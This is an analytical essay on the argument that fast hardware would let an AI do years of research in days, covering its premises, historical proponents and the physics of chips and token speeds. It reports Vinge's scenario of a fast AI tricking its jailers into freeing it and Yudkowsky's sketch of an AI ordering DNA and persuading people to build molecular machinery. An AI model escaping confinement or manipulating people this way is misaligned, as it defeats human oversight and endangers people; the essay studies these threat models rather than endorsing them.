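# The argument that faster hardware would let a machine do years of thinking in days

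## What the argument claims and who made it

According to the speed argument, a machine that can do whatever thinking a human researcher does should get through years of research in days or hours if its hardware works many times faster than a brain. Writers on the future of technology have used the argument since the 1980s, mostly to predict that superintelligence (an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in most fields) would arrive soon after the first machine with human-level ability.

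Wall-clock time, the time that passes in the outside world, equals subjective time divided by the speedup factor. Subjective time is how long a human would need to do the same thinking, and the speedup factor is how many times faster than a human a mind does it.

| Speedup factor | Wall-clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one wall-clock day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.65 days | 100 days |
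| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 2,700 years |

A year in the table means 8,760 hours of unbroken thought. Someone who works eight hours every day works 2,920 hours a year, a third as much. A machine that never stops would therefore match that person's year in a third of the time shown, or just under three hours at a factor of 1,000. Authors do not always say which kind of year they mean, so their figures can differ threefold at the same speed.

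### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A machine can match a human researcher.
2. Its hardware allows a large speedup factor.
3. Running the machine that fast is affordable.
4. Long thinking keeps producing results.
5. Thinking is the main limit on the pace of research.

Therefore years of progress fit into days.

The later sections assume premise 1 and test premises 2 to 5. If premise 2 is false, there is no fast mind. If only premise 3 is false, fast minds may exist but be run only rarely, on the few problems worth the expense. If premise 4 is false, the machine gets its thousand years but spends most of them repeating itself without making progress. If premise 5 is false, the machine finishes thinking and then has to wait for the rest of the work. For example, if half of a one-year project consists of growing cells, the project will still take six months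 even with infinitely fast thought. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job cannot cut the total time below what the other parts take.

The premises also have to hold for the same speedup. If hardware allows a factor of a million but the budget covers a factor of ten, the argument supports only a tenfold speedup.

### Serial speed and parallel copies

Suppose a derivation has 365 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a researcher does one step a day. The derivation takes a year, and adding 999 copies of the researcher doesn't shorten it, because only one step can be done at a time. A single mind with a speedup factor of 1,000 would finish in 8.8 hours, and would experience a year of subjective time. The speedup increases serial speed, the rate at which one chain of thought advances.

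If the same thousand copies had to check 1,000 unrelated papers, each taking a day's work, they would finish in a day. The single fast mind would also finish in a day, checking the papers one after another over a thousand subjective days. Copies and speed help about equally when the work can be divided, but otherwise only speed helps.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the general version of this point. A group has to split up the task and spend effort on communication between its members, so a comparably fast single mind should do at least as well at anything the group can do. The notes allow for a possible exception, which is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and this can make them more productive than one person. But a fast mind could also try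 different approaches at different times, so it is unclear how much of an exception this is.

### Who made the argument, and for what purpose

K. Eric Drexler gave an early version of the argument, and one of the most concrete, in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book about building machines molecule by molecule. He described an imaginary computer with the structure of a brain but much faster parts. It is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, cooled by rushing water and drawing fifteen megawatts of power. Drexler estimated that it would run a million times faster than a brain, and admitted that the estimate was crude. Every ten seconds, it would do as much design work as a human engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. At that rate it would do 360 years of work in an hour, which is why Drexler said it would complete the work of centuries in that time.

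Drexler also estimated that ten seconds of running would use about a dollar's worth of electricity, compared with the tens of thousands of dollars that a year of an engineer's work was then worth. This is a strong form of premise 3, though it covers only electricity, not the price of the machine.

Drexler used this argument to forecast a race. He expected automated engineering to advance many fields of technology quickly to the limits set by natural law, where progress would stop. The first country to reach those limits might gain a sudden and massive military lead, so he wanted people to start developing institutions to manage the change well in advance.

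Drexler also saw the difficulty with premise 5. He wrote that experiments would slow such systems down, "but not so much as one might expect." Engineers experiment a great deal because nobody can calculate exactly how ordinary materials will behave, such as how a new alloy will crack. His answer was the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that places atoms exactly. With precise parts, designers could calculate more and test less. For the remaining tests, assemblers would build microscopic apparatus in minutes and could run a million experiments at once. This answer is coherent, but it makes the conclusion depend on a second technology as speculative as the fast mind.

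In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge used the same factor of a million against Drexler, who had argued that people could keep such machines safe with rules or physical confinement. Vinge replied with a thought experiment about a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Given some years, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice for the jailers that also happened to set the prisoner free. Four years for the prisoner would be about two minutes for the jailers. Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity" and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that factor is more than 57,000 subjective years, but burnout would still limit premise 4, which the other versions of the argument mostly take for granted.

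Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, proposed a more modest route to the speedup, which was to wait for faster hardware. Once a machine reaches human level, hardware that is twice as fast makes it think twice as fast, with no improvement in the software. At one doubling every eighteen months, a few more doublings would yield a mind with roughly human abilities and much greater speed. Bostrom did not say how many. A 1,000-fold speedup takes ten doublings, or fifteen years, so this version is much slower than the headline claim.

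The argument also requires the doublings to make a single mind run faster. In a postscript dated 2000, Bostrom noted that IBM was planning a supercomputer that would get its power from massive parallelism, not from dramatically faster processors. He therefore recommended reading Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing performance, as a statement about how much computing a given sum of money buys. He also pointed out that brain simulations should divide well among many processors. Extra processors would speed up one simulated brain until the work could not be divided any further, and after that they would only allow more copies to run.

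Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of AI, brought the argument into the literature on human extinction with his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that physics allows a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one at the same size and temperature. By his calculation, a subjective year would pass every 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours, though the exact figure for the millennium is closer to eight and three quarters. Drexler gave ten seconds for a year at the same speedup because he counted only eight-hour working days.

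Most of Yudkowsky's discussion of fast minds addresses the objection to premise 5 that a fast mind can affect the world only as fast as its own hands, or hired human hands, can move. Yudkowsky called this a failure of imagination. Molecules interact in femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so physics doesn't require machinery to work at human speed. If a human civilization were locked in a box and could touch the outside only through very slow mechanical arms, it would put all its ingenuity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms.

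Yudkowsky then sketched one such path. The machine works out how to design proteins that fold as intended. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertised a 72-hour turnaround, and persuades or pays someone to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The proteins form a primitive molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker, and builds better ones. Yudkowsky estimated that the whole process would take about a week. He stressed that this was only a scenario he had thought of, and that a mind with the equivalent of about 19,000 years to think might find a better way.

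In this story, the machine spends that whole week waiting for the laboratories and the courier. Yudkowsky claimed that the outside world limits a fast mind at first, and that the mind will use its spare millennia to remove the limit. Like Drexler, he relied on molecular machinery for this. He was therefore not defending premise 5 as it stands.

He used the claim to argue that if the first machine to reach some threshold gains fast tools, even a tiny lead in calendar time could decide the outcome. In one of his examples, two rival AIs reach nanotechnology six hours apart, which is nearly 700 subjective years at a millionfold speedup. He concluded that safety work should prepare for the case in which the first such machine has to be safe on the first try.

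Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has the version that most readers know. It names speed superintelligence and defines it as a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster, with "much" meaning several orders of magnitude. The simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular human brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right, since an afternoon of four or five hours at 10,000 times human speed gives about five years of thinking. Bostrom's teacup example is less accurate. He describes a dropped teacup sinking to the carpet over several hours of subjective time, but a fall from table height lasts about 0.4 seconds, which is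 a little over an hour at 10,000 times human speed.

The book also describes drawbacks of being fast. Because the physical world would seem nearly frozen to such a mind, Bostrom expected it to prefer digital work, or very small manipulators, which can move faster than large ones. Long-distance communication would also seem slow. Light is roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so to a mind running at a million times human speed, a message to the far side of the globe would seem to take about as long as the flight does to a human traveller. Fast minds working as a team would therefore have to be in the same building.

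The clearest source for premise 5 as a general statement is a shorter essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. He supported this by saying that every invention and theory has had to pass through a human mind. That is true, but many also required work in a laboratory or workshop, and his observation doesn't show which step was slower.

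Yudkowsky still uses the argument. He and Nate Soares wrote in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, if not millions or billions. Their example figure of 10,000 comes from comparing 2025 transistors with neurons. The comparison is meant to show how fast human-style thinking could go in principle, not to predict how many transistor operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. They did not estimate what running at that speed would cost. They wanted to show that a machine might need to be far ahead of humans in only one or two respects to gain a decisive advantage, and speed is one respect in which physics permits a large lead.

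### What speed adds, and what it leaves out

The best-known case for rapid superintelligence does not depend on fast hardware. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s, in a passage Vinge quoted, that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra ability a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. The explosion would die out if that return were poor.

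The speed argument needs no returns of that kind, since the mind can be exactly as clever at the end as it was at the start. What it contributes to Good's case is a shorter calendar. Suppose the road to superintelligence takes ten redesigns, each of them two years of work at human speed. That is twenty years. At a speedup factor of 1,000, with no redesign any easier than before, it is about a week. (All of this assumes that redesigning a mind is thinking work from beginning to end, which is premise 5 again.)

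But Vinge argued that speeding up a mind of human ability does not by itself make it a better mind. He suspected that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would not reach any human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. "Strong superhumanity", whatever form it took, would therefore involve more than speed. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence described only faster minds.

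Bostrom's book distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. Besides speed superintelligence, there is collective superintelligence, a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system, and quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter. Speed suits long sequences of dependent steps, and a collective suits work that splits into parts. Quality might open up problems that neither of the others could solve directly, just as no number of elephants could do what a human does with language. Bostrom nevertheless held that any of the three could eventually build the other two. A fast mind may therefore reach quality superintelligence eventually, but it would have to do so through research, and someone making the speed argument cannot assume that the research will succeed.

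Participants in the reading group took up an old dispute about how far more thinking of the same quality will go. One forum member had counted significant advances in science and technology from four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly cancelling the growth in the number of scientists. The count is unpublished, and another participant objected that several explanations fit it about equally well. The member who made the count blamed organization, arguing that a scientific community cannot absorb most of what it already produces. A physicist in the thread blamed the loss of easy problems, using graphene as an example. The first experiments took a flake of the material, a substrate and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable result required stacking large, perfectly clean sheets with an insulator between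 them, adding wires at exact positions and then destroying the substrate underneath.

These explanations have opposite consequences for a fast mind. If the trouble is organization, a single mind that does the work of a thousand researchers avoids much of it, because it has no colleagues to keep up with. If the trouble is that the easy problems run out, a fast mind runs out of them sooner. In a field like graphene, it then needs a harder experiment, which takes as long to set up as before.

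## Comparing neurons with transistors

The usual case for premise 2, that hardware allows a large speedup factor, starts by comparing the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the standard figures, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, fire at most about 200 times a second. A microprocessor runs through about 2 billion clock cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times as many. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at 120 metres a second or less. Optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times as fast.

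Bostrom inferred that anything a brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen, so the brain has to do a great many things at once. Slow signals also limit its size. If any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain has to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, the volume of a ball 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could meet the same requirement at the size of a dwarf planet.

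However, no machine can have both advantages in full. For a mind running a million times faster than a human, 10 milliseconds of subjective time last 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on the clock. Light travels three metres in that time, so a machine can be at most 1.5 metres across if a signal is to cross it and return within 10 subjective milliseconds, as Bostrom requires. At ten million times human speed, the limit is 15 centimetres.

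These are also speeds of parts, and a speed of thought depends on how many steps a thought takes:

speedup factor = (machine's steps per second ÷ brain's steps per second) ÷ (machine's steps per thought ÷ brain's steps per thought)

The neuron and transistor figures supply only the first ratio. Most of the disagreement is about the second.

### The 10,000-times calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate the second ratio in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, a transistor can switch ten million times for each spike (a single firing of a neuron). If the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence, the machine can do the work of 10,000 spikes in the time a neuron needs for one.

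Yudkowsky and Soares assume that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron and must change 1,000 times in a row during every spike, with each change affecting the next. They describe these assumptions as very generous. The allowance of 1,000 corrects a simpler model, in which each neuron is either firing or not, a bank of transistors stores the pattern, and fixed circuitry works out the next pattern. Such a device would run at transistor speed, but they consider the model too simple because real spikes rise and fall at different rates and a device with its rules fixed in the wiring couldn't learn.

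They also explain that the number covers the information a spike passes on, but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors that computation would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in series, because biological computation tends to be much more parallel than serial. This is plausible, but it is a judgment, and the factor of 10,000 depends on it.

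The calculation concerns depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. If a neuron's work takes a million operations that can all run in parallel, the factor of 10,000 still holds, but the machine needs far more transistors and has to connect them all. The calculation assumes that this many transistors can be built and connected without adding delay.

### Machines that imitate neurons

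Some existing hardware runs artificial neurons 10,000 times faster than real ones. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) describes BrainScaleS-1, a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across whose analog circuits behave like neurons, so no processor has to calculate what each neuron does. It typically emulates one second of neural activity in 0.1 milliseconds. Its neurons are simplified, and a wafer holds about 200,000 of them, with some 43 million synapses (connections between neurons). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, so matching its synapse count would take more than two million wafers. The second generation, BrainScaleS-2, runs at only 1,000 times biological speed, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022).

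Digital simulations are more flexible but much slower still. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a standard test circuit that represents one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. They ran it at a record 22.7 times real-time speed. Researchers hope to reach 100 times. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the computing time, and most of the rest went on collecting and delivering spikes. When the team used eight chips instead of four, the simulation slowed to 15.6 times real-time speed at best.

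A machine that simulates a whole brain needs longer connections. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer, where one hop across the network takes 1.07 microseconds (millionths of a second). A neuron that fires a hundred times a second leaves 10 milliseconds between spikes. At 10,000 times human speed, that gap shrinks to one microsecond, so a spike crossing even one hop would arrive after the next one was due. Signals between distant parts of a real brain also take several milliseconds, so this delay does not rule out a factor of 10,000, but it leaves such a network no time to spare. At a factor of a million, the network would be about a hundred times too slow.

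A thinking machine doesn't have to copy neurons, and Yudkowsky and Soares did not propose that it should. The AI systems that now do research work are language models, whose delays are easier to count.

### Erdil's objection

The researcher Ege Erdil did that count. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected to comparing neurons with the clock of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being about three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, the model passes numbers through a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer is matrix multiplication, which combines a list of numbers with a large table of stored ones. Erdil's estimate for the A100, a GPU made by Nvidia, runs as follows:

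1. The chip's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but nothing useful happens in one tick. Reading from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.
2. Because of these delays and the time needed to start each job, any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds or so.
3. A multiplication that makes efficient use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds.
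4. A typical large model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, which makes 200 in sequence.
5. 200 multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model can write 50 tokens a second.

At that rate, one token takes 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million clock ticks. The chip can handle many requests in that time, but that doesn't speed up any one of them, since each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

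Fifty tokens a second is about 37 words a second, while a person reads about four, though Erdil called the two speeds "not too far" apart. Reading speed is also a poor standard, because speed trades off against quality. GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than GPT-4, and a program that picked tokens at random would be faster than either. An ordinary computer multiplies whole numbers billions of times faster than a person, but people don't conclude from this that it thinks faster.

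Erdil therefore preferred to compare total computation. By one common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. A large model in early 2024 needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations for each token. A brain's worth of computation could thus produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and Erdil concluded that the models of that time did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. The same estimate implies that humanity as a whole does 8 × 10^24 operations a second. Erdil would accept that AI cognition had become faster in an important sense if all AI systems together did far more than that.

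Total computation is a reasonable measure of how much thinking the world's machines do, but it has a serious drawback for the speed argument because it doesn't distinguish one fast mind from a thousand slow copies. The 365-step derivation in the previous section would take the fast mind less than nine hours and the slow copies a year. The brain estimate of 10^15 operations a second is also doubtful for this purpose. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* pointed out that it describes activity inside the brain, and that a different process might reach the same conclusions with far fewer operations.

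### What survives of the 50 tokens

Later systems have far exceeded 50 tokens a second. In 2026, the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip ran the large model DeepSeek R1 at more than 700 tokens a second for a single user. The estimate failed as a limit because its third step assumed that chips would be used efficiently, which physics doesn't require.

*How fast can we perform a forward pass*, an earlier analysis by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, shows how an operator can gain speed by using GPUs less efficiently. The operator can cut each matrix into square blocks and give each block to a different GPU. If the blocks and the batch of requests both shrink by a factor of k in each dimension, each GPU has k³ times less arithmetic to do but uses only 1/k of its capacity. The multiplication therefore finishes k² times sooner, so halving the efficiency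 makes it four times as fast.

Splitting the work across more chips stops helping when the delay in sending data between them, one or two microseconds, takes up most of the time. Steinhardt estimated that a cluster of 512 to 2,048 A100 GPUs would take 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication in practice. A model with 160 multiplications in sequence would need about 0.7 milliseconds per token, while a human takes roughly 250 milliseconds to read a word.

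Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research arm, put the remaining delays into one formula:

time per token = the larger of (arithmetic time, memory time) + synchronisation time

Memory time is how long the chips take to read the model's stored numbers, which they must do for every token. Synchronisation time is how long they spend waiting for each other's results. Davies and colleagues assumed three synchronisations per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds across a large group of chips. For a model with 100 layers, that comes to 0.45 milliseconds per token, which would limit the system to about 2,200 tokens a second even with infinitely fast memory and arithmetic.

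The study put the maximum speed of the largest models it covered at 650 to 780 tokens a second for one user, on 128 chips with the memory in use in 2025. Better memory would raise this to between 1,500 and 2,800. Passing 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter inputs or algorithms that do more of the work in parallel. When a system serves only a few users at a time, its arithmetic units are idle at least 99% of the time, waiting for data.

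Erdil's main point, that a clock tick is not a unit of thought, holds even though the number did not. Even at 700 tokens a second, a chip with a one-nanosecond tick goes through more than a million ticks per token, and it spends most of them waiting.

Comparing single steps can also mislead, because the machine's steps are faster but it uses more of them. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* notes that the brain recognizes an object in under 300 milliseconds, with signals crossing only about ten synapses in a row, while artificial networks for the same task have many more layers than that.

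### Circuits built for one model

Most of the waiting occurs because general-purpose chips keep a model's numbers in memory and fetch them when needed. In several replies to Erdil, commenters proposed building the model into the circuit. One imagined a separate multiplying unit for each of the 175 billion numbers in a model the size of GPT-3. An H100 has roughly 560,000 such units, so the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. The commenter estimated that it would run one to two million times faster than a brain.

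Another reply explained why, in theory, so much speed might be available. Multiplying two matrices takes many operations, but few of them have to wait for others. With enough circuitry, a machine can compute all the products at once, then add them in pairs, add the results in pairs, and so on. Adding 16,384 products this way takes 14 rounds. Erdil's 200 matrix multiplications would then need only about 3,000 operations in sequence. At a nanosecond each, that is 3 microseconds per token, more than 6,000 times less than Erdil's 20 milliseconds. This figure leaves out the time signals spend in the wires.

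Erdil answered that those wires would limit the clock speed. A machine with 10^15 multiplying units, on the same scale as the brain estimate, would cover about two square kilometres. If a signal had to cross a kilometre of it on every tick, the clock could run at no more than about 300,000 ticks a second. The commenter had credited the brain with 1,000 cycles a second, so the speedup would be at most about 300, not a million. The commenter replied that engineers would split the machine into thousands of chips, with a cluster for each layer, so no signal would have to cross the whole machine in one tick.

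Both are partly right, and a rough calculation shows how much the speedup limit depends on the layout. Suppose the machine has 187 layers, the number the commenter allowed for a quick human reaction. Laid flat, each layer would be a square about 100 metres on a side. Light crosses that in a third of a microsecond, which limits the speedup to about 3,000. If the chips were stacked, which Erdil also mentioned, at one millimetre per chip, each layer would fit in a cube about two metres on a side, and the limit would rise to roughly 140,000.

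Stacking the chips makes it harder to remove the heat. Another participant in the thread saw heat as a reason for optimism, because a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. A machine that computed as efficiently as the brain could therefore run 100,000 times faster in the same volume before it gave off as much heat as the processor. But current chips are much less efficient than the brain. Even at the brain's efficiency, speeding up one 20-watt brain a millionfold would take 20 megawatts, which is close to the 15 megawatts Drexler gave for the sapphire block.

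The company Taalas has built a small version of the dedicated circuit. Its chip, announced in February 2026, has the language model Llama 3.1 8B wired into it, so that storage and computation share the same silicon. Bajic wrote in the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, that the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, or one every 59 microseconds. That is 340 times Erdil's estimate. But the model has only 8 billion parameters (the stored numbers), compared with about 670 billion for DeepSeek R1, and Taalas compressed most of them so heavily that the quality of the answers fell. The chip therefore confirms that dedicated circuits remove most of the delay, and it is consistent with Davies and colleagues' prediction that speeds above 10,000 would require smaller models. Bajic wrote that a chip holding a frontier model was due in the winter.

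### Distance outside the machine

Light-speed delays grow with distance. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres along the Earth's surface to the far side. A mind running a million times faster than a human would experience that as 67,000 seconds, or more than 18 hours, so sending a question and getting an answer would take a day and a half for that mind.

| Distance | Time for light to cross it | Subjective time at 10,000 times | Subjective time at 1,000,000 times |
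|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.3 nanoseconds | 33 microseconds | 3.3 milliseconds |
| 100 metres | 0.33 microseconds | 3.3 milliseconds | 0.33 seconds |
| 20,000 kilometres | 67 milliseconds | 11 minutes | 18.5 hours |

These are minimum times, and signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain could spread through a large building with its parts only a few subjective milliseconds apart, much like the parts of a brain. At a million times faster, a signal would take a third of a subjective second to cross the same building.

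### What physics permits and what anyone builds

The writer Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* makes the fullest case that current speeds are far from any limit. It starts from a programming task that a 70-billion-parameter model finished in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens a second, and lists ten ways to cut that time. Some reduce how much the model has to write, such as using programming languages designed for very short code or training the model to reach an answer without spelling out every step. Others shrink the model or remove its slowest layers. The rest make the hardware faster, through higher clock speeds with better cooling, chips built for one model, circuits with the model's numbers wired in, and components that compute with light.

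Gwern would not be surprised if all of these methods together cut the task to 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster. This is a guess, and nobody has combined them. The estimate also mixes doing the same thinking faster with doing less thinking. A model that writes a program in fewer tokens finishes sooner because it has done less thinking, and this supports the speed argument only if the shorter thinking is as good as the longer thinking it replaces.

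Gwern also doubted that anyone would need complicated programs to run within milliseconds. The commenter who proposed the dedicated machine expected nobody to build it, because the same silicon and power earn more in slower systems shared by many users. The fastest arrangements in this section all leave expensive hardware idle or tie it to a single model, and that cost bears on premise 3.

On this evidence, physics very probably permits speedups in the thousands. Simplified neurons already run 10,000 times faster than real ones, and the sequence of operations needed to produce a token is short enough to finish in microseconds. A millionfold speedup is much less certain, because everything the mind uses in a single thought would have to fit within a metre or two without overheating. Neither figure measures how fast an existing AI system thinks, which depends on the size of the model, how many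 tokens it needs to solve a problem, and how many chips its operator is willing to leave idle.

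## How fast current models generate thought

Most of the leading AI models of late 2026 write between 50 and 110 tokens a second for a single user, and a few services run large models roughly ten times faster. Calculating how much faster a model thinks than a person also requires an estimate of how fast people think. Depending on the estimate used, the calculated speed of the same model can be eight times or ten thousand times that of a human.

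### Measured speeds

Google's Gemini 4 Neon generates about 110 tokens a second and the slightly older Gemini 4 Carbon about 57, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's Intelligence Index ranks models on nine combined tests of ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which topped the index in November 2026, generates 103 tokens a second at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Claude Opus 5, which led an earlier version of the index in the summer, generated 52.8, according to the news report *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

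OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in the Intelligence Index in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives its prices and scores but not its output speed. The closest figure is for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* lists that model at 71 tokens a second, though Artificial Analysis has also listed it at 54.

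A gap of that size for one model suggests that these speeds depend on the provider's servers as well as the model. The figures for Anthropic's latest release suggest the same. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports the company's statement that the new models generate tokens up to 30% faster than the previous generation. But Artificial Analysis had measured Fable 5.1 at 69 tokens a second, which makes Fable 5.2 nearly 50% faster. Any single measurement is probably accurate only to within about a third.

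The faster services run the same models on different hardware, or on the same hardware in a different way. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. The service uses chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. In May, Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second. VentureBeat (2026) reported that this was 23 times the speed of the model's median provider, which therefore ran it at about 43 tokens a second.

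Ordinary GPUs can also generate tokens well above the standard speeds. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a version of GPT-6 Astra that generates tokens up to eight times faster than the standard one. If the standard version generates 54 to 71 tokens a second, the faster one would generate up to about 430 to 570.

The "up to" speeds that OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic give are peaks, and a user's average will be lower. Speed alone is a poor guide to ability. In July 2026 the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens a second, but neither it nor the second-fastest model was among the four most capable.

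### Why one chain of text is slow

A language model generates tokens one at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

The speed at which chips read memory limits how fast Kimi K2.6 can generate tokens. Its trillion weights include 384 groups called experts, and for each token the model uses eight of these plus one that is always on, for a total of 32 billion weights. At four bits each, the chips must read 16 gigabytes for every token, often from different experts than for the previous one. An H100 reads a little over 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading 16 gigabytes would take it about 5 milliseconds. Even with instant arithmetic, it could not generate more than roughly 200 tokens a second.

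In practice the model is too big for one GPU, so several GPUs share the reading. This helps only until the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for each other. Past that point, according to Cerebras (2026), adding GPUs makes the model slower.

Cerebras avoids most of the fetching by keeping the weights on the processor itself. Each of its wafers has 44 gigabytes of fast memory spread across 900,000 cores, which together can read 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) a second. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 20 wafers, each holding a few of the model's layers, and a token's intermediate results pass from one wafer to the next.

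At 21 petabytes a second, reading 16 gigabytes would take less than a microsecond if the weights were spread evenly. But at 981 tokens a second, each token takes about a thousand microseconds, so memory is no longer the main delay. Most of the time must be spent doing the layers' arithmetic in order and moving results between cores and between wafers, delays that Davies and colleagues counted separately from memory.

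The other common method is speculative decoding, which Cerebras uses as well. It works as follows:

1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, say four.
2. The large model checks all four in one pass. It can do this because the draft supplies the tokens that each later position depends on, so no position has to wait.
3. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and puts its own token in that place.
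4. The small model drafts again from there.

If the large model accepts three of the four drafted tokens on average, each pass yields four tokens (three from the draft and one of its own) in little more time than it takes to generate one. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the output has the same statistical distribution as the large model's own, so the method does not reduce quality. The speedup is greatest on predictable text. Routine computer code is easy to draft, but a step that the small model would not predict still takes the large model a full pass. This is a drawback for the speed argument, because original research presumably contains more such steps.

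### From tokens to subjective time

The simplest conversion divides a model's output speed by the speed at which a person types or speaks. A typist manages about 40 words a minute, or 0.9 tokens a second. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second.

Inner speech, the voice in which people talk to themselves, seems a better match for thinking, and it is faster. The blog essay *The Edge of a Second* describes an experiment by Sam Tilsen, published in *Cognition* in 2024, in which people said part of a phrase aloud and part silently. Each additional word took less time when said silently. The speed of inner speech during an hour of hard thought is much less clear, so the table assumes that it is twice as fast as talking.

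| Model and output speed | Speedup over typing | Speedup over speech | Speedup over inner speech (assumed rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 53 tokens a second | 60 | 16 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 103 | 120 | 31 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast, 750 | 840 | 225 | 110 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras, 981 | 1,100 | 290 | 150 |

One could also measure human speed by the rate at which researchers produce finished work. Suppose a researcher spends six months, or about 780 hours of concentrated work, on a paper of 10,000 words. That is one token every three and a half minutes, and by this standard Claude Opus 5 is 11,000 times faster than a person. The comparison is unfair because it counts everything the model writes, including its false starts, but only the part of the researcher's thinking that reached the page. People can easily make this mistake when they watch a model produce a long report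 in a few minutes.

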